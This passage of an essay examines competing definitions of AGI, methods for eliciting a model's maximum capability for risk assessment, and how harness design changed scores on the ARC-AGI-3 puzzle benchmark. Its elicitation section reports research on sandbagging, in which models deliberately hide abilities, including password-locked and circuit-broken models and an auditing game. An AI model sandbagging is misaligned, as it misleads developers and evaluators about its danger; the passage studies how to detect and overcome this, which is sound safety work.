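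Industry leaders also disagreed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### More precise definitions

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

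The cut-off date rules out memorisation, provided no later text gets into the training data. To pass, a system would also have to decide what a new theory of gravity should look like, as Einstein did. The recent proofs required no such decision, because the Riemann hypothesis had been a precise question since 1859. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum post, quotes Hassabis as saying that he had always treated the ability to invent hypotheses as a benchmark for AGI. In the same interview he said that an AGI should perform consistently across all cognitive tasks. The Einstein Test would not show this, since a system might derive general relativity and still be very bad at planning a journey. Nor would failure show that a system was below human level, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed.

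Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a more ordinary standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many cognitive tests vary together. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. Many of the tasks are simple for people, such as remembering the gist of a story or noticing what is missing from a picture.

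| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
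| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to keep learning new information. Their definition comes closest to Chollet's on this point. A new employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would make little progress in the job, however well they reasoned. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its scores don't show how Astra would do.

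The totals also depend on choices that the psychological theory does not settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the researchers still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities and how to combine the results. For example, a system that is perfect at everything except storing memories, which it cannot do at all, would score 90% and seem almost human if the abilities were weighted equally and added together, but it would score zero if the total were set by its weakest ability.

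Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposes a weaker standard, "minimal AGI", which requires a system to do the ordinary mental tasks that most people can do, according to StationLM's *Google DeepMind*. He reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The Einstein Test is therefore a test of full AGI. The standard of a well-educated adult is much closer to minimal AGI, though many typical adults would not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' mathematics requirements.

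Minimal AGI demands only a modest level of skill, but it still requires breadth. A model that can prove famous conjectures could therefore fail to qualify because it cannot do something most people do every day. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this breadth makes progress hard to measure, because a test is much easier to build around one specific task than around generality.

### Whether people would meet the standard

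People do not learn unaided either. A surgeon has spent about twenty years in education, and even an untrained adult has learned from parents, teachers and a language full of other people's ideas. If schooling doesn't count against the surgeon, it seems unfair to count training against a model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a bias called "anthropofabulation", in which critics judge machines against an inflated view of human ability.

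Some of the standards are open to the charge that many people would fail them. Most people would fail the Einstein Test. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the total score to auditory processing, so a deaf scientist could lose most of those points and be judged to fall short of "general intelligence", which nobody would accept. The puzzle games can also be hard for people, since the foundation could include a game that only two of its ten testers had finished.

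Chollet's definition allows preparation but takes it into account for people and machines alike. "Unaided" here means without help designed for the particular task. The members of the public who played the games had been to school, but had not been taught those games there. A chatbot has also been educated, by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It is therefore not at an unfair disadvantage when it and a person are given a task that nobody has prepared either of them for.

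The answer is incomplete, because nobody knows how to count what people inherit. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution shaped brains that readily pick out objects and expect them to persist, while a language model has to learn this from data. If evolution counts as part of a person's preparation, the model's enormous training looks less wasteful. A test restricted to core knowledge requires only what people start with, but it doesn't give the machine the same starting point.

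People also get plenty of help made for particular tasks. A lawyer who moves into tax law takes a course and asks colleagues, and this doesn't show that the lawyer cannot learn. A rule against all such help would be stricter than what we expect of employees. But the lawyer can notice what they don't know, find the right course and judge when they have learned enough. A model that did this for itself would meet Chollet's standard. If engineers had to diagnose the model's weakness and prepare the lessons, they would still be doing part of the learning.

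## The case for measuring the most a model can be made to do

How a model acquired a skill matters little to someone deciding whether the model is safe to release. If criminals used it to break into a hospital's network, the harm would be the same whether the skill came from general training, a purpose-built harness or a week of prompting. Risk assessors therefore want to know how well a model performs for the most determined user it is likely to have, and a low score under default settings does little to reassure them.

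In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, available only to a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Testing Fable 5 on those tasks would mostly measure its safeguards. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have no reason to keep the safeguards on.

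METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an example protocol that assumes someone might steal a model. The thief might then prompt the model or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until it could carry out harmful tasks by itself.

### A maximum that nobody can measure directly

Let *s*(*m*, *e*) be the average score that model *m* would get on a test under setup *e*, where the setup includes the prompt, the harness, the tools, the thinking time and any further training. The quantity that matters for danger is the highest such score that somebody with budget *B* could reach:

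*C*(*m*, *B*) = max *s*(*m*, *e*), over all setups *e* that cost no more than *B*

*C* is the highest score across all of these setups, and an evaluator can try only some of them, so every score is a lower bound on *C*. Trying another setup can raise that bound but never lower it. A high score can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but a low score cannot show that it is safe, because an untried setup might score higher.

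The bound holds for a setup's true average, but a measured score also includes luck. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on the same twenty questions and reports the best score is partly selecting for lucky runs, so that score may overstate what the model can reliably do.

The definition also needs a rule about what a setup may contain. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use the example of translating single French words. A prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is fair, but one that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the ability being tested. They call a capability hidden if a fair prompt would bring it out but nobody on the evaluator's side knows that prompt.

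This rule may be too strict for someone worried about misuse. A criminal who needs a dictionary is as dangerous as one who doesn't, provided the dictionary is easy to get. What the budget should cover therefore depends on the threat. A customer who can only send prompts has fewer options than somebody who holds the weights. METR says a company planning to publish a model's weights should allow for the fine-tuning others might do.

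### How evaluators search for it

Evaluators often begin by removing refusals, using helpful-only models that developers train for this purpose. Anthropic used one in July 2026 to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability such a campaign would need, which is more reassuring because it does not depend on the model continuing to refuse. Anthropic later ran the same kind of test on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1.

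The next step is to tune the prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026 by government bodies from ten members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, recommends dividing the test questions into three sets. The evaluator experiments freely on two to five questions, tunes the prompt and settings on 70–80% of the test questions, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. According to the document, tuning on the questions that produce the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. That mistake would let the lucky prompt from the earlier example into the published result.

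The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the American standards agency, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". Evaluators should also record how much reasoning effort they allowed, whether safeguards were on, and how any attempted jailbreak affected the results. The document mostly leaves agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) to other guidance, including METR's.

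METR tells evaluators to improve the prompts, the harness and the model's training together on one set of tasks, then test the resulting system on another. The computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of having a person do it. Evaluators then read the failed runs to find out whether the model caused the failure or whether there was a bug in the task, the scoring or the harness. They also check that the success rate approaches 100% as the tasks get easier. Failure at very easy tasks may mean the setup is faulty, though this sign is less reliable for current models than for people because the models' abilities are so uneven.

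The search stops when another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. This practical rule still allows for slow or surprising improvements, so METR adds a margin before comparing the result with a danger threshold.

The effect of a margin is easiest to see in METR's own scoring, which sorts tasks by how long they take a person. Level *L* contains tasks that take between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages. If the sum is *L*, the model's "horizon" is 4^*L*/60 hours. In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none above them. The sum is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If somebody finds a better harness after release and success at the fifth level rises from 10% to 60%, the sum rises by 0.5 and the horizon doubles,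 because 4^0.5 is 2. With a threshold of two hours, the model would have passed before the improvement but been stopped after it.

In 2024, METR thought that a time horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. The best models have since gone well past an hour on comparable measures, so a company can no longer rely on that rule and has to estimate more closely the most its model can be made to do.

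### How scores rise with the budget

Thinking time is the easiest part of a setup to vary, and evaluators measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised their usual token limits on a set of hacking tasks. Older models had gained little from longer runs because they lost track of the task. Models released from about November 2025 kept improving, and they solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

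Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over 5 percentage points, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. Each gain costs more than the last, but an average run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10, and none cost as much as $60. An attacker could easily afford that. An evaluator pays more, because estimating a success rate takes many tasks and several runs of each.

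*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern, with no plateau, for seven models in simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. The company attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could finish it.

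AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at that budget. A laboratory that kept its token limit fixed to make results comparable would have underestimated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

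Hacking might be a special case, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in other fields. They used the same simple harness throughout, let the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long for their context windows, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
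|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. Thinking time still matters on the two programming tests, where the gains were small because the usual budgets are already large. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million on those tests, the increase was about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but giving the models hundreds of times more barely helped. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running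 code, and medical advice offers no such check.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 when it did not. As with the repeated tries discussed earlier, the larger figure describes the model together with a checker. Which figure better reflects the danger depends on how quickly a criminal can check the model's answers. A hacker finds out at once whether a stolen password works, so the larger figure is more appropriate. Somebody following a model's laboratory advice may need weeks to discover a mistake, so the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

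The same reasoning applies to comparisons with people. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr, 2026) points out that on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best AI agent but had four times as much time.

### Testing the search on abilities known to be there

If evaluators search for an ability and don't find it, either the model lacks it or the search was poor. To tell these apart, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Few natural examples exist, so Greenblatt and colleagues made some in 2024. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Because they could see the full performance by entering the password, they knew how much each method had missed.

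Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on one subject usually recovered performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When a mediocre model wrote them, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below what it could do with the password, no matter how many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the good ones. This recovered most of the ability at coding but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced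 a correct solution to reward.

These locks may have been unusually easy to open. Greenblatt and colleagues had added them in a short final stage of training, and earlier work had found that such training changes a model only superficially. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock. The researchers also warned that real hidden abilities might be harder to bring out, because they had specifically trained the strong behaviour that their methods then recovered.

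In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden abilities harder to recover. Besides password-locked models, they built "circuit-broken" ones, in which training also diverts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (adding something to the model's internal activity as it runs). Prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for code. Steering failed, and they recommended fine-tuning.

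Two studies from 2026 complicate that advice. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that steering had failed because of how people did it. A model's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, *h*. Le and colleagues took the average difference between *h* when the model answered honestly and when it held back, and scaled it to a direction *v* of length 1. The usual method adds a fixed amount along *v*. They instead replaced the model's position along *v* with *t*, its typical position when honest:

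*h* → *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *t v*

In one model, accuracy stayed low until this position had moved about 60% of the way from its locked value to its honest value, then jumped, so a smaller shift would have missed the hidden ability. Across eleven password-locked models, the new method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 94%, 99% and only 44%.

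These figures are less useful to an evaluator than they look. Le and colleagues found the honest position in the password-locked models by recording what happened when the password was present, but an evaluator looking for a real hidden ability would have no password. The method also failed on circuit-broken models.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested models of the same two kinds without using the password. On a password-locked version of the open model Mistral, putting five solved examples in the prompt brought accuracy to 58%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached only 28%. On a circuit-broken version, the five examples reached 27% and fine-tuning reached 58%. Their own method, which adjusts a small number of the model's internal components, reached 52% on the first model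 and 57% on the second. An evaluator who had used only one of the two ordinary methods would have badly underestimated one of the models. This is why the definition takes the maximum over all setups, and why evaluators need to try several kinds of method even after one has worked well on another model.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models have already done this in contrived tests without being told to. A developer misled by sandbagging could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

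*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice models built to underperform. One team at AISI and its partner organisations prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless given a password, and a second team tried to identify them. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. It wrongly suspected all three models that did not underperform, partly because the first team had given them odd habits such as overusing double negatives. When the rules allowed the second team to train the models, it classified two correctly.

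Yet training on one correct example fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, though the team ran out of time during the game and restored one of them only in a later analysis. Evaluators may therefore be able to remove underperformance they can't detect, and removing it is enough for measuring the most a model can do.

The game also showed how hard it is to separate finding an ability from teaching it. On one set of hacking tasks, the password raised a model's success by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35 points. Innocent models improved too. Several reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. A skill that one example can teach is almost as worrying to someone measuring danger as one the model already had, but the noughts-and-crosses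 score is useless for judging how well a model reasons.

### Objections to measuring the maximum

One objection is that evaluators can never prove they have found the most a model can do, because there is always another method to try. Taken to its limit, this doubt would lead them to judge every model too dangerous to release.

Evaluators reply that they do not need the exact maximum, only good reason to think it lies below a threshold. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by raising the token limit until the model stops solving new tasks. If several methods and a second team also find no gains, the model is less likely to have much hidden ability. Some researchers go further and edit a model's weights or internal activity, which Le and colleagues, following earlier work, describe as giving an upper-bound estimate. But their own edits recovered nothing useful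 from the circuit-broken models, so this kind of estimate is a better lower bound, not an upper one.

This reply works when a model's score is far below the threshold. Near the threshold, the uncertainty about elicitation may exceed the remaining gap, as in the example where one better harness doubled the horizon. A flat curve may also reflect the test more than the model. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their plateaus hold only for their own harness and rules, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly when only the harness was changed.

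Evaluators are also least able to find the abilities that most exceed our own. Fine-tuning needs good examples, and nobody could write examples of something no person can do. Evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead if a program can recognise success, as in mathematics, and the model sometimes succeeds. Without expert examples or an automatic check, they have little beyond prompting, which misled the team in Taylor and colleagues' game.

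Another objection is that a model's maximum performance is not what people get in ordinary use. Someone who types a question into a chatbot does not spend 50 million tokens on it or tune the prompt on hundreds of similar questions. A company choosing customer service software needs to know how the model usually behaves, so a score from the most favourable setup would mislead it.

People who measure danger can accept all of this because they are answering a different question. The International Network says that elicitation need not aim at the upper limit, and that a test of a customer-facing product should resemble its real use. McFadyen and colleagues would have evaluators publish the whole curve of scores against budget, which would indicate what almost anyone could do with a small budget and what a well-funded group could do with a large one. As tokens get cheaper, ordinary users can afford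 results that once took an unusual budget, so the maximum score can serve as an early warning of what the default release will do later.

The objection is stronger when someone uses a chatbot's best performance to show that it reasons at human level, because part of the credit may belong to the engineers who found the setup, as Chollet would point out. An estimate of danger should still include their work, since someone misusing the chatbot would benefit from it. An evaluator comparing the chatbot with a human expert has to say how much of the setup was specific to the test and whether the expert had comparable help.

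## Whether the software around the model counts

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of puzzle games, shows the effect of a harness more clearly than any other benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another. The two harnesses differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model could still see when it chose its next move, and neither gave it any hints about the games. Other teams have written harnesses that also guide how a model works through the games, and some of these reach 100% with a model that officially scores about 30%.

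### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, makes a move, and sees what changes. The possible moves are five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and each game uses a selection of these. Nobody tells the player what the moves do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying them. In a public game called FT09, clicking a tile changes its colour, and small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once, as Lehmann and Vahdati explain in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026).

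The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Outside the tutorials, random moves should almost never succeed.

The foundation scores a model by counting its moves. Reasoning between moves is free, so a model can think for an hour before each click without losing points. For every level that the model completes, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the score as

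level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human standard is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it earns (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it earns 1%. An official run would end before 100 actions, because the foundation stops a run once it has used about five times the human number of actions on a level. The lowest official score for a completed level is therefore about 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. A model that beats the human standard earns a bonus, but the foundation caps its efficiency at 1.15 times the human level so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. (The paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the capped figure, which allows 132%.) The bonus can make up for slow play elsewhere in the same game, but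 not for unfinished levels. A model that completes three of the five levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average across all games.

Oddly, these rules give 25% to a model that completes all five levels with twice the human number of actions, but 40% to one that matches the human number for three levels and then gets stuck. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 objects that squaring punishes below-human performance for no good reason, and that the test is most informative when a model is already close to human level. Low scores need careful reading because a model that finishes every level and cuts its actions from 5 times the human number to 1.6 times would go from 4% to 39%, even though it could already solve all the games.

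### What 100% means

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no instructions and only one attempt per game, though they could restart a level. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation discarded sessions in which people raced through the games without trying, and it kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

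To set the human standard for a level, the foundation ranked everyone who completed it from fewest actions to most and chose the upper-median finisher, who is third out of four or five. It left out people who never completed the level. On the last level of a hard game, the standard might come from whichever of just two finishers took more actions. A score of 100% therefore means taking no more actions than the typical finisher on each level, though no single tester had to do that on every level.

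OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored much lower, at 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a motive to find a low figure, since it published the estimate alongside its own model's 38.3%. But the scoring rules make a figure well below 100% likely. Players who give up lose the later levels, which count most. Players slower than the standard lose more through the squaring, while faster players gain little because of the caps. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that some people solved each one, but it does not mean that a typical person would score 100%.

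### From under 1% to 100%

The games come in three sets: 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Scores on different sets are not comparable, and the foundation has contradicted itself about which are harder. Its April paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize's current testing policy states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games (13.3% against 7.8%), which fits the older description.

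When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple puzzle games, and it traced much of the problem to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans and inferences behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 grids. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, and a model playing at that pace would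 have been unable to see its first moves by the time it finished.

OpenAI changed two settings. It let Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of the record. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, so on this account the official test measured the model under worse conditions than ordinary users get.

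The foundation first defended its harness as the same for everyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet then allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. Harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remained off limits. Chollet conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue", since companies offer different settings.

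The foundation now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's model, and the model can carry forward only what it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own system for managing memory, including retained reasoning and compaction. The foundation doesn't normally give models extra tools, such as a program for running code, under either harness. The November scores below for the Standard harness come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The other November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

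| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (presumed) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. The harness can also change which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points on the Standard harness but trails it slightly on the other harness. That slight deficit may be chance, since the foundation runs each test once.

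ARC Prize found that more reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the Standard harness from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. Astra scored 98.4% at medium effort and, as Constantin noted, 96.7% with the reasoning setting turned off. A model that loses its earlier conclusions has to work out the game again before each move, so much of the extra reasoning on the Standard harness probably went into repeating earlier work. Consistent with this, when Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

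### What a model loses when it forgets

Lencevicius (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *When the Harness Decides Success*, beginning with a task much simpler than the games. A model saw a fact, did some routine work, and later had to choose the fact from ten options. By then, a harness with a short memory had deleted the message that contained it. When OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna could look the fact up again, it always did so and answered correctly. Without that option, it was right in only 7.5% of episodes, about what guessing would give. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also succeeded whenever it could look the fact up, but declined to choose an option when it couldn't.

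As Lencevicius acknowledges, a model will obviously fail to report a fact it cannot see. The result is still useful because it indicates that forgetting matters when the information appeared once and never again, whereas models can recover information that is still available. The puzzle games fall between these cases. A player who forgets what a key does can press it again, but that uses an action, and the score penalises extra actions. Forgetting can therefore lower a model's score even when it does not stop the model from winning.

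Lencevicius then took the foundation's two harnesses apart. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played four public games under four versions of the software:

| What the harness kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recent messages only, with an invitation to write notes | 9% |
| Recent messages plus a summary of older ones, with the invitation | 63% |
| The same summary, without the invitation | 36% |
| The summary plus the model's own earlier reasoning, without the invitation | 72% |

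Summaries and notes closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, even though the model had no access to its earlier private reasoning. None of these changes gave Gemini any information about the games.

The exact shares are very uncertain. Lencevicius counted one run of each version on each game, and two runs of the same version on FT09 scored 58% and 18%. He chose the four games partly because the gap between the harnesses was large in them, so the average gap across all the games may be smaller. But the jump from 9% to 63% is hard to attribute to chance alone, since two of the four games went from below 20% to a perfect score.

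Memory was not enough for Gemini to win all the games, either. In the foundation's own runs on all 25 public games, Gemini won none with the Standard harness and only nine with the Provider Adapter. Gemini is a weaker model than Astra and could not match Astra's results with the Provider Adapter.

### When the designer supplies the strategy

The foundation originally ruled out harnesses because, as *ARC-AGI-3* explains, people can write strategies for the test into them. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying what people did. The harness is in effect a look-up table, so it would score the same with any model or with none.

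Less extreme designs also contain human knowledge. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. Its designers had decided in advance that a player should look for such actions. The network scored 12.58% on three hidden games, while chatbots scored below 1% on a larger set of games the following March. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a well-chosen search method could accomplish more than a far more capable general model.

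For its main evidence, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results varied widely. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

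These two results support a weaker conclusion, that a harness tuned on a few games does not work reliably on others. Neither game was among the three the researchers had built the harness for, so the 97.1% shows that a harness can succeed on an unfamiliar game. The Duke harness let the model write code to search its own record of past moves, which mostly helps it remember. Perhaps poor memory held Opus 4.6 back on one game, while on the other it lacked some ability that a record of moves could not supply.

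Some competitors have found that their own strategies made their systems perform worse. The foundation's 2026 competition on the Kaggle website requires entrants to use models that anyone can download. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes the three leading designs at the end of June. The winner, called the Duck, gave a small model a live programming session and let it improvise. Its developers reported that hand-crafted tools made the model worse. The runner-up included rules that favoured clicking on small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons, a clear case of a person directing the software where to look. The third team wrote code to generate and compare candidate moves, but got its best score with all of that code switched off. Lencevicius notes that all three winners of the second round of prizes, which closed at the end of September, had built on the Duck.

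### How Claude Opus 5 went from 30% to 100%

The most striking results come from Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that writes every grid and move to a file. Opus 5 can search the file, submit a list of moves, and write programs to test ideas. It wrote 734 of these programs over 25 games. NVIDIA reached 100% with AVO, an agent system it first used to speed up software for its chips. AVO stores what it has learned across long runs, and a supervising component redirects it when it stops making progress. Tycho, an academic system, also reached 100%. It has the model build a program that simulates each game and correct it during play.

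The official 30.2% came from the semi-private games, while all these systems played the public ones, which their designers could study beforehand. This weakens Strands's claim that its result measures how much intelligence goes unused without a harness. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because its run also used a different reasoning setting. Nobody has published these systems' scores on the semi-private games, so it is unclear how much of the 70-point difference would remain there.

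The public results can still be arranged by what the harness contributed.

| Harness on the public games | Model | Score | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Recent moves and notes |
| OpenAI's two settings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | The model's own memory |
| Strands | Claude Opus 5 | 99.95% | A complete searchable record and code |
| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Long-term memory, code and supervision |
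| Tycho | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | A method: simulate the game |
| Replay of human moves | None needed | 100% | The solutions |

OpenAI's settings clearly restore memory, and the replay harness clearly supplies answers, but the systems between them are harder to classify. Strands says it used the same minimal software as its customers, but its published code also borrows tools and a file layout from PRO-LONG, a research system for these games. The software also gives the model a perfect, searchable record of every grid, which no human player has. AVO began as a more general system, although NVIDIA modelled parts of its interface on VISTA, another system for the same games. Tycho supplies the most strategy of these systems, because its designers decided how the model should think about an unfamiliar game.

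### Which score to compare with people

The Provider Adapter score is the better one for comparing Astra with the people who tested the games, because it gives Astra the kind of memory they had. Every tester remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If the foundation had erased their thoughts after every click and let them keep only what they had written down, many would have scored far below 48%. With memory, Astra beat the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and the model deserves the credit for this because the harness contains no strategy for the games.

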